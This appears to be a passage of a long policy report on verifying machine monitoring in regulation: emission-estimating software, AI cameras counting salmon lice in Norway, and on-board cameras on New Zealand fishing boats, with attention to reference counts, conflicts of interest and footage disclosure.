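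Even with that doubt, Surat is an encouraging example of what a regulator can achieve without buying the monitors itself. The board still had the plants pay for the monitors, but it took control of how calibration factors were calculated and how missing data were treated. The experiment tested these rules together with the permits and fines, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered most. Gujarat is now setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, and Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

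### Estimating emissions with software

A predictive emission monitoring system estimates emissions from data that the plant already collects, such as fuel flow, temperature and pressure, instead of measuring them with an instrument in the chimney. American operators use such systems mainly for nitrogen oxides from gas turbines and boilers. The plant or its vendor installs a temporary analyser, runs the equipment at various levels of output, and fits a statistical model or neural network to the results, using the analyser's readings as the reference measurements. The finished system is an AI monitor in the full sense.

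The plant therefore influences what the model learns. If all the training data come from a freshly tuned burner, the model may keep predicting clean combustion after the burner has worn, unless the wear affects the temperatures or other inputs. A conventional sensor has its own faults, but it would be in contact with the dirtier gas.

The Environmental Protection Agency tests these systems under a rule called Performance Specification 16. A system that a plant uses to prove continuous compliance must go through at least 27 comparisons with a standard chimney test, nine each at low, medium and high output. The main measure is relative accuracy:

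(|d| + |c|) / R,

where R is the average of the chimney tests, d is the average difference between them and the software, and c is the margin of error on that difference. The result must be no more than 10% when emissions are above 100 parts per million, and no more than 20% when they are between 10 and 100.

Suppose the chimney tests average 200 parts per million, the software averages 188 and the margin of error is 4. The relative accuracy is (12 + 4) / 200, or 8%, so the system passes the accuracy test even though it reads 6% low. But it fails the rule's bias test because the difference of 12 is larger than the margin of 4, so the plant must multiply its later estimates by 1 + 12/188, or about 1.06.

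Because of this correction, a plant that tried seven vendors and bought the system with the lowest estimates would lose most of the advantage at the first test. However, the plant usually hires the testing company and knows the date in advance, so it can have the burner tuned the week before. The correction then removes the error the software makes when the burner is well tuned, which may differ from its error during the rest of the year.

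## AI cameras that count lice on salmon farms

In Norway, vendors of AI cameras that count lice on farmed salmon have had to show that their systems agree with farm staff's hand counts. Those counts are a weaker reference than the chimney tests that limit how accurate software for estimating a plant's emissions can be.

Salmon lice are small crustaceans that feed on the mucus and skin of salmon. Their larvae drift from farm cages to wild salmon and sea trout. Norway therefore limits farms to an average of 0.5 adult female lice per fish, and to 0.2 for six weeks in spring, when young wild salmon swim out to sea. A farm that exceeds the limit has to delouse its salmon, which is expensive and hard on the fish.

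Farms report their lice every week and count each cage weekly or fortnightly, depending on the water temperature (Djupevåg, *Forvaltningsmessig håndtering av telleusikkerhet og automatiske systemer*). Staff net 20 fish from a cage (10 at some times of year), anaesthetise them and look for lice. The Norwegian Food Safety Authority (Mattilsynet) uses the counts to decide where to inspect. The counts also feed the "traffic light" system, which helps determine how much salmon farming may grow in each stretch of coast (Djupevåg and Rokkones, 2025, *Status automatisk lusetelling*). The farm employs the people who do the counting, and a low count can save it a treatment and help its neighbours expand.

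### Counting with and without an auditor

Salmon farms in British Columbia count their lice every month, and Canada's fisheries department occasionally audits a count on a date arranged with the farm. Sean Godwin and colleagues analysed the public figures from 91 farms for 2011 to 2016, using a model that allowed for the growth of louse populations. In months with an audit, counts of the salmon louse rose by a factor of 1.18 (95% credible interval 1.06 to 1.31), and counts of a second species, *Caligus clemensi*, rose by a factor of 1.95 (1.57 to 2.42). Godwin concluded that the counts in months without an audit "seem to be underestimates", according to Simon Fraser University, where he did the research (SFU 2020).

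The BC Salmon Farmers Association blamed the researchers' model, according to Fish Farming Expert's *BC lice miscounting claims 'inaccurate, unsupported'*. It said the researchers had estimated what the counts should have been, using unclear assumptions that ignored real ocean conditions. It added that even the researchers' figures were well below the level that requires treatment, and that a certification body had audited 80% of the province's Atlantic salmon farms.

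The researchers did need a model, because nobody can observe the same farm in the same month both with and without an audit. If the department happened to audit farms when their lice were increasing unusually fast, the model's estimate of the audit's effect could wrongly include that increase. The association's other two points are weaker. Some farms could have exceeded the limit even though average levels were low, and more audits can't show how farms count when no auditor is there.

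The study also can't show whether staff undercounted lice out of dishonesty or haste. *Caligus* lice are small and easy to miss, so their count would rise the most if staff simply looked harder during an audit. The cause makes little difference to wild salmon, but it affects which remedy would work, because training helps only people who can't count well.

In 2011 the Atlantic Veterinary College carried out 28 audits at 16 farms in New Brunswick, on Canada's east coast, to test how well farm staff count lice. Elmoslemany, Whyte and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Sea lice monitoring on Atlantic salmon farms in New Brunswick, Canada*. An auditor and a farm employee each took ten fish from the same cage at the same time, and neither saw the other's results. Their counts of adult females did not differ significantly. The auditors found more adult males and younger lice, and the staff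 tended to report lower numbers than the auditors when there were many lice. Elmoslemany and colleagues suggest that inexperienced counters overlook the smaller lice.

The farm employees in New Brunswick knew that an auditor was counting beside them, so their results are evidence of how well they can count when observed, not of how they count in an ordinary week. The same limitation applies to an earlier audit in British Columbia, which found no significant difference between farm staff and auditors in 28 of 32 comparisons. That audit also averaged its figures over all farms in a quarter, which could hide differences at individual farms. Public bodies paid for the New Brunswick study, and three salmon companies provided in-kind support.

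If staff in British Columbia are as skilled at counting adult female lice as staff in New Brunswick, much of the difference in audited months probably comes from effort or the choice of fish, and more training would do little to reduce it. Godwin and colleagues proposed either independent counters or unannounced audits after a farm has collected its data, according to The Narwhal. The fisheries department replied that it was "very confident" in its programme and that companies had corrected every deficiency without a prosecution. But auditors who arrive by appointment can find only the deficiencies that are still present that day.

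### From a photograph to a count

A camera could remove much of this problem, because it watches the fish day and night whether or not an auditor is present. It also photographs fish as they swim, so no lice fall off in a net. The Norwegian company OptoScale sells a camera housing that contains a stereo camera for judging distance, a high-resolution colour camera and two lamps. The system produces a count in seven steps:

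1. A trained model finds the fish in the video and crops an image of each one.
2. The stereo camera measures the distance to the fish, and the system keeps only fish that are in focus.
3. The software discards images that are too poor to use.
4. A second trained model marks the lice and sorts them into adult female salmon lice, other mobile salmon lice, and *Caligus elongatus*, a related species.
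5. The software traces the outline of the fish and ignores any louse outside it, which is probably on another fish.
6. It counts a louse on the outline once, because a camera on the other side could see it too. It counts a louse inside the outline twice, to allow for the side of the fish that is out of view.
7. It averages the results into a daily figure for the cage.

Suppose 1,000 usable images show 100 adult females inside the outlines and 20 on the edge. The count is (2 × 100 + 20) / 1,000, or 0.22 per fish, above the spring limit. A detector that missed one louse in ten would report 0.198, just below the limit.

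Someone has to choose the camera's position, the standard for a usable image and the detector. Position mattered little in one Norwegian test, where cameras at 6 metres and at 8 to 11 metres in the same cage showed similar trends, but both were close to the main school of fish. A camera far from the school might photograph too few fish, or unrepresentative ones.

### The Norwegian trials

Norway's Institute of Marine Research (Havforskningsinstituttet) tested OptoScale's system in 2023 and 2024. Bui, Folkedal and colleagues report two trials in *Standardisation of manual louse counts for validation of automatic camera systems*. The first ran from August to November 2023 in four small cages, each with about 3,000 salmon. The second began that winter in four full-sized cages at a commercial farm, where the cameras ran until late summer.

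The institute's staff made quick counts like those on most farms, holding each fish in the air for less than 30 seconds. They also made careful counts, which took about a minute per fish, by laying the fish in a shallow tub of seawater, wearing a headlamp, and using tweezers to move lice onto white paper. They also sieved the anaesthetic bath for lice that had fallen off. At the commercial farm, they could compare these results with the weekly counts by the farm's own staff.

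The Norwegian Seafood Research Fund, which gets its money from an industry levy, paid for the project, and the European Union contributed. One of the four authors worked for OptoScale, and the company that runs the commercial farm also took part. OptoScale had an interest in showing that its camera worked, but it did not control the reference measurement, because the institute made the careful counts.

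It is less clear how independent the camera's results were of the careful counts they were compared with. Bui and colleagues don't report whether OptoScale saw those counts before it finalized its detectors. They also mention that a shortage of *Caligus elongatus* limited the model's training, which suggests that OptoScale trained it partly on images from the trials. A blind test with a fixed version of the software would remove this doubt.

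When the staff in the small trial counted lice on the same fish both ways, they found 5.6 times as many attached young lice with the careful method, in water, as they did in air, and 1.27 times as many mobile lice. The difference was negligible for adult females, the only stage with a legal limit. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Referansemetode for manuell lusetelling (AutoSOP)* gives a similar comparison, in which experienced counters working in air found 93% of the adult females but only half of the small mobile lice.

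The quick method alone would therefore lower a farm's legally important figure by only about 7%. But at the commercial farm, careful counts almost always gave higher estimates than the farm's weekly counts, sometimes by more than chance would explain. Lice that fall off before the count may account for some of the difference. In preliminary data from another project, about 8% of adult females fell off while workers crowded the fish together with a net, and more can come off in the anaesthetic bath. The trials don't separate these losses from careless counting, so it isn't clear how much farms undercount adult females in particular.

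The camera's counts followed the careful counts much more closely than the farm's counts did. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means two sets of counts rise and fall together perfectly.

| Type of lice | Camera and careful counts | Camera and farm counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult female salmon lice | 0.981 | 0.686 |
| Other mobile salmon lice | 0.924 | 0.756 |
| *Caligus elongatus* | 0.696 | 0.180 |

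The correlation of 0.981 comes from cages with between zero and seven adult female lice per fish. A high correlation is easier to get over such a wide range, so this is weak evidence that the camera is accurate between 0.2 and 0.5, where the legal limits are. On average, the camera's figures were higher than the careful counts when there was less than one adult female per fish, and lower when there were more. Lice that cluster on heavily infested fish may be hard to tell apart in a photograph.

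The low correlation with the farm's counts is partly due to small samples. At the commercial farm, the standard error averaged 27% for counts of 20 fish and 36% for counts of ten. Even two careful counts of 30 fish from the same cage there correlated at only 0.82 for adult female lice, because there were so few of them. The correlations therefore mainly show that the farm's counts were noisy. The evidence that they were also too low comes from comparing them directly with the careful counts.

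OptoScale had one software detector for clear water and another for murky water, and the researchers compared both with the careful counts. The most worrying result came from the small trial, where the clear-water detector found only about one in five mobile lice when visibility was below six metres. The murky-water detector matched the careful counts well throughout.

At the commercial farm, both detectors worked in winter, when visibility exceeded 12 metres. In spring, when the limit falls to 0.2, algae clouded the water and the clear-water detector began to undercount. A vendor could test that detector honestly in January and get an excellent result, but it would still miss many of the farm's lice in May.

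### When the reference is too low

When the project began, Mattilsynet had allowed farms to replace hand counts with a camera only when the camera's counts closely matched hand counts from the same cages. Bui and colleagues warn that a camera tuned to match hand counts will probably underestimate lice, as hand counts do.

Suppose each fish carries an average of 0.30 adult female lice in May, but the farm's staff find only 0.18. If the vendor tunes the camera to match the staff's counts, it will also report 0.18, just under the limit. Because the camera reports every day from thousands of images, its figure will look more trustworthy than the hand count it came from. Nobody has falsified a reading, and the camera would get a perfect score if it were tested against the farm's own counts.

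As a remedy, the institute proposes using careful counts as the reference. Bui, Folkedal and colleagues (2024) say in *Standard operasjonsprosedyre for manuell lusetelling til validering av automatisk telling* that these are often twice as high as ordinary farm counts. They suggest carefully counting lice on 30 fish per cage every two weeks, in at least four cages for six months, which comes to at least 1,560 fish. The period must include spring and summer, and the vendor must not train its model on images from the test. The camera's counts should have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the careful counts for each type of louse.

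As with the dust sensors in Surat, a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent undercount, so the procedure adds a correction. If the camera's counts tend to be 20% higher than the careful ones, for example, the vendor can reduce them by 20% before reporting. (This slightly overcorrects, since 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96.)

The correction could remove real lice from the figures. A hand counter, however careful, misses lice that fell off in the crowding net, but a camera can photograph them while they are still on the swimming fish. If 8% of adult females are lost this way, a perfect camera would count almost 9% more of them than a perfect hand count, and the vendor would wrongly scale the camera's count down to match.

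A single correction for the whole year could also hide errors that vary with the season. If a camera read 20% too high in clear winter water and 20% too low in spring, its average error could be zero, but it would show 0.19 in May when the true level was 0.24. Comparing the camera with careful counts separately for each season would catch this.

A new version of the software may also count differently from the version that passed the test. Bui and colleagues recommend repeating the whole test after a major hardware change. After a major software update, the vendor could run the new version on stored images from the original test, which is far cheaper than catching another 1,560 fish. This works only if someone keeps the images and records which version produced each count.

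### Seven systems and no approved method

The regulator, Mattilsynet, has been able to exempt farms from hand counting since 2020. An exemption covers specified cages for a set period, according to Mattilsynet's *Veiledning om kravene til søknader om å bruke nye metoder* (2020). About 30 companies received one in 2024, and they used seven systems in total. Djupevåg and Rokkones, who work for Mattilsynet, stressed in December 2025 that it had not approved any method. They also said that accuracy varied widely and that some systems in use did not count well enough.

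Their judgment draws on the research projects, Mattilsynet's own inspections and counts made when farms delouse their fish. The disagreement between the systems had been clear for some time. In September 2024 a Norwegian trade magazine ran an article, listed in Vandeskog (2024) as *Slår fast*, about large gaps in automatic lice counting.

Djupevåg and Rokkones don't name the poor systems in their slides, and the systems in a separate field comparison were also anonymous. Naming the poor systems while farms are still allowed to use them could backfire, because a farm that wanted low counts would learn which camera to buy. It would be safer for the regulator to withdraw those systems' exemptions and then publish the results.

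The exemptions of 2024 came with four conditions:

- The company had to check that the method was suitable and document this in its internal control system.
- The developer had to agree to take part in research projects started by the authorities.
- The system had to show both the number of lice it registered and the number after calibration.
- A hand count made under official supervision could override the developer's figure.

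The third condition makes it possible to spot a vendor that scales its counts down to match a farm's. The fourth is the strongest, because it lets the regulator correct a camera without understanding its software. How well it works depends on how often inspectors come and whether the farm knows the date in advance. Using the careful method would also help, since an inspector who counts quickly could replace a correct figure with one that is too low.

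However, Djupevåg and Rokkones list only the research condition as continuing in 2025. Research may eventually produce a better test, but it doesn't correct wrong counts in the meantime. If the override has lapsed, the regulator has given up its most direct protection while some cameras are still inaccurate.

In the longer term, Mattilsynet is considering making automatic counters compulsory. It wants a figure that the equipment produces without human influence and that inspectors can verify. Under its plan, an accredited body would certify each vendor's equipment against requirements in the regulations and a Norwegian standard. A third party would then check that the equipment kept working as required. These checks are essential because certification shows only that the equipment met the requirements when it was tested.

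The plan as presented leaves open who would pay the certification body. In most product certification, the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. That arrangement would give certifiers the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat, except that the camera manufacturer would be paying them instead of the farm. Mattilsynet could avoid this by assigning certifiers and collecting the fee itself. Companies are already positioning themselves for the work. In *Sea Lice Monitoring of Tomorrow*, for example, the assurance company DNV promotes its own method of building trust in lice counters.

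The standard will not settle how to test accuracy, because the Standards Norway committee writing it had taken validation out by December 2025. Accuracy requirements will therefore have to come from the regulations, which need a reliable reference method. Such committees work by voluntary participation and consensus, according to Haugen. In December 2025 the committee was aiming to consult on the text and finish it in the first half of 2026, and in February 2026 the standard was still a draft.

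The LuseMet project is studying that method from January 2026 to March 2027, again with money from the Norwegian Seafood Research Fund. It will measure how much careful counts vary between counters, samples and ways of catching fish, and how well they agree with the cameras' counts. Participants record the figure the camera system gives for reporting, while Havforskningsinstituttet gets the camera's counts for the preceding five days directly from the vendor, so it can check whether the reported figure matches the underlying data.

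But a fish health biologist employed by the farm may make the careful counts, so the farm could still influence the reference measurement. The detailed procedure leaves less room for this than an ordinary weekly count does. The institute could test for such influence by comparing the results of in-house and outside biologists.

### The cost of an honest camera

Some farmers fear that a camera will find more lice than their staff do and that they will have to treat their fish sooner. Two neighbouring farms might both have 0.25 adult female lice per fish in spring. If one buys an accurate camera and reports 0.25, it has to delouse, while the other counts by hand, reports 0.18 and does nothing. The first farm pays for both the camera and the treatment, and larvae from the second can still infect its fish.

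A farm in this position has reason to keep counting by hand or to look for a camera that gives low readings, and the seven systems in use give it some choice. The industry told Mattilsynet it was worried about how the agency would treat automatic counts while only some farms used cameras (Mattilsynet, 2026). It wanted farms to benefit from better technology rather than be penalized for using it.

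A temporary higher limit for farms with cameras would remove the penalty, but the regulator would have to know how much higher each system's counts are than hand counts. A farm whose system undercounts would also get an allowance it didn't need. Requiring every farm to switch to cameras on the same date would be simpler and would remove the disadvantage of going first, but Mattilsynet would need enough certified systems to supply the whole industry. In the meantime, it could improve hand counts by requiring the careful method, which would also reduce the gap between the two neighbours.

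In late 2025, Mattilsynet spent six weeks building a prototype with OptoScale and DNV to test how cameras could send their counts directly to the agency. For each cage and day, the prototype received the average numbers of adult female lice and mobile lice, an uncertainty score for the adult female count, and the sea temperature. It also received a code identifying the camera and the version of the counting algorithm.

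If a farm's count fell by 30% overnight, the regulator could use the version code to check whether the software had changed, and could compare counts from all farms before and after the same update. But the vendor defines the code, so the rules would have to state which changes require a new one. A small change to the standard for usable images could alter the count as much as a new detector would.

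Daily reporting is another safeguard. A farm that had to report only one day a week could send the lowest of its seven daily counts, which would have much the same effect as choosing whichever of seven vendors gave the lowest readings. Mattilsynet gave this as a reason for collecting every day's count.

The prototype collected no images because the agency's staff saw no strong need for them. The developers also dropped early fields meant to help verify that the counts were representative, after concluding that verification was complicated and probably belonged elsewhere. Without images, Mattilsynet can see that a camera reported 0.18 but can't check whether it missed any lice. Vendors could store the images for a few months and let inspectors request a random sample, so the agency wouldn't need to receive every image.

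Mattilsynet wants to be sure that nobody alters a count after the algorithm has produced it, but the prototype doesn't guarantee this. The data can pass through the farm's own computer system on the way. Whoever submits a count can also correct or delete it later, and the later of two reports for the same cage and day applies. Farms need a way to correct genuine mistakes, and a permanent record of every replaced figure, with the reason for the change, would allow this without letting them erase unfavourable counts.

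The trial couldn't show how the system would work in daily use. The farms did not trust the arrangement enough to share identifiable data, so the participants replayed old counts with company and site names hidden. Mattilsynet has not yet decided how much downtime to accept, how long a farm may use modelled figures in place of missing counts, or whether the farm must explain a gap. If farms can replace missing days with favourable estimates, switching off a camera during an outbreak could benefit them, as switching off a dust sensor could have benefited polluters in Surat without the punitive rule for missing data.

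### From a limit to a quota

A proposed reform would make small errors in the counts more valuable. According to Sandvik, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Lakselusregulering*, in 2025 a government white paper suggested a possible quota for lice, and ministries asked three agencies to draft proposals emphasising quotas and fees. Djupevåg and Rokkones call automatic counting a precondition for carrying out the white paper.

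In June 2026 researchers from several Norwegian institutes advised the fisheries ministry on how many lice would be acceptable. They started from the government's goal that lice should kill no more than 10% of any wild salmon or sea trout population (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Råd om akseptabelt utslippsnivå av lakselus*, 2026). To protect salmon, the median acceptable number of adult female lice at any one time ranged from about 900,000 to 4 million, depending on the production area. To protect sea trout, which spend longer near the coast, it ranged from about 80,000 to 1.25 million (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Lusekvote*, 2026). The institute has also proposed the areas in which the state would regulate lice emissions.

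The original idea was a quota for the larvae each farm releases. The researchers recommended counting adult females instead, because this is more predictable for farmers and easier to enforce. It also suits camera counting, because the cameras agreed best with the careful counts for adult females. But the reported number would still depend on equipment the farm buys.

Under the present limit, an undercount helps a farm mainly when its true level is near 0.5 adult females per fish, or near 0.2 in spring, but under a quota it could help at any level. Take a farm with one million fish, 0.15 adult females per fish and a quota of 150,000 lice. An accurate camera would show that the farm had used its whole quota. A camera that missed a fifth of the lice would report 0.12 per fish, and the farm could add 250,000 fish before it appeared to reach the quota.

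The regulator would also need to know how many fish are in each cage, because a farm's total lice count is the average per fish multiplied by the number of fish. It gets fish numbers only once a month, which it considers too infrequent for a quota, and it has no source of daily figures. A farm could therefore stay within its quota on paper by underreporting its fish numbers, even if its camera counted lice accurately.

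## Cameras on fishing boats in New Zealand and the United States

Norway's salmon farms buy the cameras that count the lice on their fish. In New Zealand, the government owns the cameras on inshore fishing boats, stores the footage and employs the people who review it, and it charges the industry part of the cost. Skippers still write the official record of their catch, and the government uses the footage to check it.

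The use of cameras to monitor fishing boats is usually called electronic monitoring. Cameras film the fishing, someone watches a share of the footage, and the regulator compares what they saw with the skipper's report. A skipper may prefer to leave dolphin captures out of that report, because a run of them can lead to restrictions on a whole fishery.

Some New Zealand boats carried cameras before the government required them. Moana New Zealand, a Māori-owned fishing company, said it had voluntarily kept cameras on its inshore contract trawlers for eight years, according to the NZ Herald. It warned that people outside the industry expected too much of the cameras. The Cabinet decided in 2017 to require them across much of the inshore fleet, but the plan fell behind schedule. A trial began in November 2019 on boats off the west coast of the North Island, where the Māui dolphin lives, and the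 main rollout ran from August 2023 to early 2025. About 220 boats now have cameras.

### From the deck to the reviewer

Dan Bolger, then a deputy head of the government agency Fisheries New Zealand, explained the system to the fisheries minister in *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (2024). Each boat has two to four cameras and a small server, and the skipper can watch the pictures on a screen in the wheelhouse. The footage travels over a mobile network to a data centre, where software matches it to the skipper's electronic report of the same fishing event, such as one tow of a trawl net. The agency then picks events for its reviewers in Wellington and Nelson, who record what they see. If their record differs significantly from the skipper's, compliance officers may look into it.

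By February 2024 the reviewers had watched about 2,100 of almost 6,500 events and referred 41 of them, from a small number of boats.

How the agency chooses footage to review matters as much as how much it reviews. Bolger described a random selection guided by risk. Seafood New Zealand, the industry's trade body, later said that reviewers focus on high-risk areas and on trips involving protected species, and also make some random checks. According to its figures, the cameras recorded over 37,000 events in the year to June 2025, and reviewers watched about 27% of the footage.

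Reviewing a haul because the skipper reported a dolphin can confirm that report, but it can't reveal a dolphin that another skipper left out. Suppose a reviewer spots 90% of the unreported dolphins in the hauls they watch. If the agency chose all of the 27% it reviews at random, each hidden dolphin would have a 24% chance of being found. A skipper who hid five, in separate hauls, would have a 75% chance of being caught at least once. If only a third of the reviewing were random and the rest included none of that skipper's hauls, those chances would fall to 8% and 34%.

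### Letting a model choose the footage

A trained model could review all 37,000 events and pass the most suspicious to a person. In February 2024, people still did the reviewing in New Zealand, and Bolger listed greater use of AI only as a possible way to reduce the cost of capturing, sending, processing and storing footage.

The table compares three approaches, with or without a model, for an invented fleet. The boats make 10,000 hauls, 100 of which contain a dolphin that the skipper didn't report. The agency can watch 1,900 hauls, and its reviewers never miss a dolphin.

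| What the reviewers watch | Unreported dolphins found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 hauls at random | 19 | 100 |
| The 1,900 hauls that the model scores highest | 80 | Unknown |
| The model's top 1,000, plus 900 of the rest at random | 73 | 100 |

The second plan finds the most dolphins, but it gives the agency no way to learn about the other 20. If the model is bad at recognising an animal that falls out of the net before it reaches the deck, it gives those hauls low scores. Nobody then watches them or corrects the model, as with the leak detector whose staff reviewed only its alarms. The third plan finds seven fewer dolphins but lets the agency estimate the total. That estimate would typically be off by about 16, compared with about 21 for purely random review, so using the model also makes the estimate slightly more accurate.

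Using a model to limit what the cameras record is riskier. It might save more money, because the monthly charges of the contractor, Spark, vary with the amount of footage. But if the model on the boat detects no activity and stops recording, reviewers can't check whether it was right. Keeping complete recordings of some randomly chosen trips would at least show how often it was wrong.

If the fishing industry pays for review, it saves money on every haul that the model sets aside. This gives the industry a reason to favor a higher threshold for sending footage to a person, which will look efficient and may well be, as long as someone still watches a random share of the footage set aside.

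### What skippers reported once the cameras were on

Human observers covered about 5% of fishing events before the rollout, according to *The cameras were working*, an opinion article in B2B News. Fishers' reports changed quickly once boats had cameras. The table gives the changes Bolger told the minister about in February 2024 and the later figures in RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024). Both sets of figures compare reports made with cameras on board to those made from 2018 until the cameras arrived.

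| What skippers reported | Change by February 2024 | Change by April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin captures | 2.5 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Albatross interactions | 3.7 times as many | More than 3 times as many |
| Number of fish species in the catch | Up 25% | Up 34% |
| Volume of fish thrown back | Up 30% | Up 46% |

Greenpeace said the figures revealed "mass under-reporting". Jeremy Helson, then the chief executive of Seafood New Zealand, attributed most of the rise to people being more vigilant, with some seasonal variation. The two explanations overlap, because if vigilance produced the extra reports, the earlier reports left a good deal out. As with the lice counts that rose when an auditor visited, we can't tell from the figures whether the omissions were careless or deliberate.

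The dolphin figure probably rests on few animals, since it went from a 2.5-fold increase to a sevenfold one in two months. If the boats had previously reported two dolphins over a similar period, those increases would mean five and 14 dolphins, and a couple of bad hauls could explain much of the difference. But the increase has lasted. In April 2025, with many more boats filming, skippers were reporting 6.1 times as many dolphin interactions as before the cameras, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*.

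Still, a before-and-after comparison can also pick up other changes, such as where the boats fished or where the dolphins were. The government installed the cameras in stages, so it could check for these changes by comparing boats that already had cameras with similar boats still waiting for theirs. It would be surprising if they explained the whole increase, because a sixfold rise is large and so many kinds of report went up together.

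Seafood New Zealand also objects to percentages reported without quantities. Its example is a 950% increase that amounted to roughly one more fish per fishing event. B2B News identifies the fish as kingfish and the amount as 7.7 kilograms per event. The objection is fair, but across a fleet, one extra fish in each of 10,000 events would add up to 10,000 fish that the people setting catch limits didn't know about. Even a handful of deaths matters for an animal as rare as the Māui dolphin.

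Some fishers changed their fishing methods as well as what they recorded. Officials had expected to equip about 300 boats, but by early 2024 the number had fallen to 255. Bolger attributed this mainly to fishers giving up methods that require a camera. Some fishers who trapped rock lobster and also used set nets, which stand in the water and can entangle dolphins, stopped using the nets.

That may be good for dolphins, but it also shows that fishers respond to the limits of the rules. Set-net boats of 8 metres or less don't need a camera. In 2024 Liz Slooten, a zoologist at the University of Otago, told RNZ that 129 netting boats had no cameras. If netting moved to those boats, the camera footage would show fewer captures whether or not fewer dolphins died.

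The rules on recording hours have loosened slightly. Since 18 December 2025, cameras can be off while a boat is at anchor, drifting or powered down, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries (2025), the parent ministry of Fisheries New Zealand. They must still record fishing, sorting and the journeys to and from the fishing grounds. Forest & Bird, a conservation group, had feared that crews would also be allowed to switch them off on the way to and from port. Leaving cameras off at the permitted times should do little harm if crews sort their catch on camera, though position data could help check whether a boat reported as drifting is actually fishing.

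### Charging the owners of the fish

The government set aside NZ$68 million to install the cameras and run them until mid-2025. Bolger's briefing forecast running costs after that date of NZ$15.3 million a year, or about NZ$60,000 for each of the 255 boats. Officials thought they could recover NZ$10.5 million of this from the industry under the existing principles. Savings on human observers might offset up to NZ$5 million.

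Quota owners, who hold rights to shares of the catch and may not own a boat, pay for the cameras. New Zealand's *Fisheries (Cost Recovery) Rules 2001* required them to cover the full cost of installing and maintaining the cameras for the fishing years 2023–24 to 2025–26. The rules split this cost among fish stocks in proportion to the value of the catch. Suppose the equipment costs NZ$3 million in a year, and boats with cameras land fish worth NZ$150 million, of which NZ$30 million is snapper from one area. The owners of quota for that snapper stock together pay a fifth of the bill, or NZ$600,000, and someone with a tenth of the quota pays NZ$60,000.

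This makes the levy a better arrangement than a contract between a boat and a camera company. The quota owner owes the same NZ$60,000 whether the cameras find ten dolphins or none, and can't get a gentler reviewer by threatening to go elsewhere. (There is a partial exception. If officials decide that particular stocks make the risk in an area worse, those stocks alone pay for the area's cameras, so bad findings could in principle raise a fishery's bill.)

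In September 2025 Fisheries New Zealand's *Cost recovery proposals for on-board cameras* (2025) went further, proposing that quota owners pay for the equipment, the review of footage and the compliance work of fishery officers from 1 October 2026. The government would pay for the rest. It is unclear whether the government adopted the proposal. In July 2026 the published rules still covered camera charges only up to the 2025–26 fishing year. The ministry had asked for comments on the 2026–27 levies that June, according to its *Annual report published and consultation open on proposed 2026–27 levies* (2026).

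The industry has two main objections to paying. Sealord, a large deep-water fishing company, told RNZ that accurate reporting is a public good, so the government should fund it. Moana New Zealand's objection was about what the state had promised. It said the cost would fall on Māori quota owners and reduce the value of assets they had received in a treaty settlement. Neither objection is a reason to think that payment would distort the findings. The public-good argument is also weakened because the industry already pays the full cost of the observer programme, which serves the same public.

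The fisheries minister, Shane Jones, took a middle position. RNZ (2024) reported in September that he planned to keep the camera levies to about what observers cost. Such a cap protects fishers from an open-ended bill, but it could weaken monitoring if the agency made up the shortfall by reviewing less footage.

### A bill to keep the footage private

The Official Information Act lets New Zealanders request information their government holds, including camera footage. In practice, the ministry usually offers a written summary, and sometimes still pictures or a viewing at its offices.

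In March 2026 Jones introduced a Fisheries Amendment Bill that would permanently exempt the footage from the act. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) explains that the ministry could still use the footage for purposes such as enforcement and research, and that people could still ask for written summaries. Anyone who knowingly disclosed footage in breach of the rules could be fined up to NZ$50,000. The Ministry of Justice had advised a maximum between NZ$5,000 and NZ$10,000.

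One argument for the bill is privacy. The government requires fishing crews to work in front of its cameras, and some of them live on their boats for months at a time. Footage of a lawful catch can also look terrible on the news. Another argument is that publishing footage could weaken monitoring. Officials can't watch everything, so they depend on skippers to report accidents truthfully, and a skipper who expects an honest report to lead to a viral video may stop reporting honestly.

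John Allen, the Chief Ombudsman, who reviews refusals to release information, accepted much of this but thought the bill "unnecessary and excessive". The Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's comments on Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026) points out that existing law already lets the ministry withhold footage to protect privacy, commercial secrets or the future supply of information. No Ombudsman had ever had to recommend releasing a full camera recording. Demand was also small. The ministry had answered only 18 requests by July 2025, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026).

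Allen's stronger point is that if nobody outside the ministry can see the footage, or ask an Ombudsman to look at it, they can't tell whether a summary describes the event fairly. The public would lose its means of checking the ministry, which could still check the skippers. Allen suggested the narrower change of letting the ministry release footage on enforceable conditions. That would meet most of the privacy concern without keeping footage of the worst cases from the public.

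The bill did not pass. Recreational fishers, who number about a million, campaigned against it, mostly because of its other provisions, such as letting commercial boats sell undersized snapper. Two governing parties, National and ACT, withdrew their support, and Jones told a parliamentary committee in June that he was pausing the bill (MacManus, 2026, *Why fisheries policy is such a hot issue this election*). It could return. Jones's party, New Zealand First, was among those still negotiating a coalition on 1 December 2026, after the election (Chapman, 2026, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*).

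### Regulatory capture or cost recovery?

B2B News suggests that the bill is a case of regulatory capture. Critics can easily say this about any policy that an industry likes, so it helps to consider the levy and the footage separately.

The levy looks like ordinary cost recovery. The industry pays it and has complained about paying. The government chose the contractor by public tender and controls the equipment and the review of footage. A regulator captured by the industry would more likely have let the boats choose their own camera companies, or had taxpayers cover the whole cost. The cap on the levy did favour the industry, but a minister could reasonably worry about doubling a fishery's monitoring bill.

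The evidence on the footage is more troubling. According to MacManus, Jones once chaired Sealord, and his party has received large donations from fishing companies and people in the industry. The disclosure statement records that the industry supported almost all the proposals that went to consultation, and that officials tested parts of the bill with an industry forum. Environmental groups and most of the recreational fishers who responded opposed the proposals. The exemption addressed a harm that had hardly occurred, and the penalties were at least five times what the justice ministry thought appropriate.

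Some facts point the other way. According to the ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement*, officials also preferred the exemption and expected it to reduce transparency only slightly. That may mean the policy had merit, or that the officials had come to share the industry's view. The law on tracing farm animals had already set a precedent by keeping its data out of the same act. Jones's old company, Sealord, had little direct stake in the cameras because it fished in deep water and had none on its boats in 2024.

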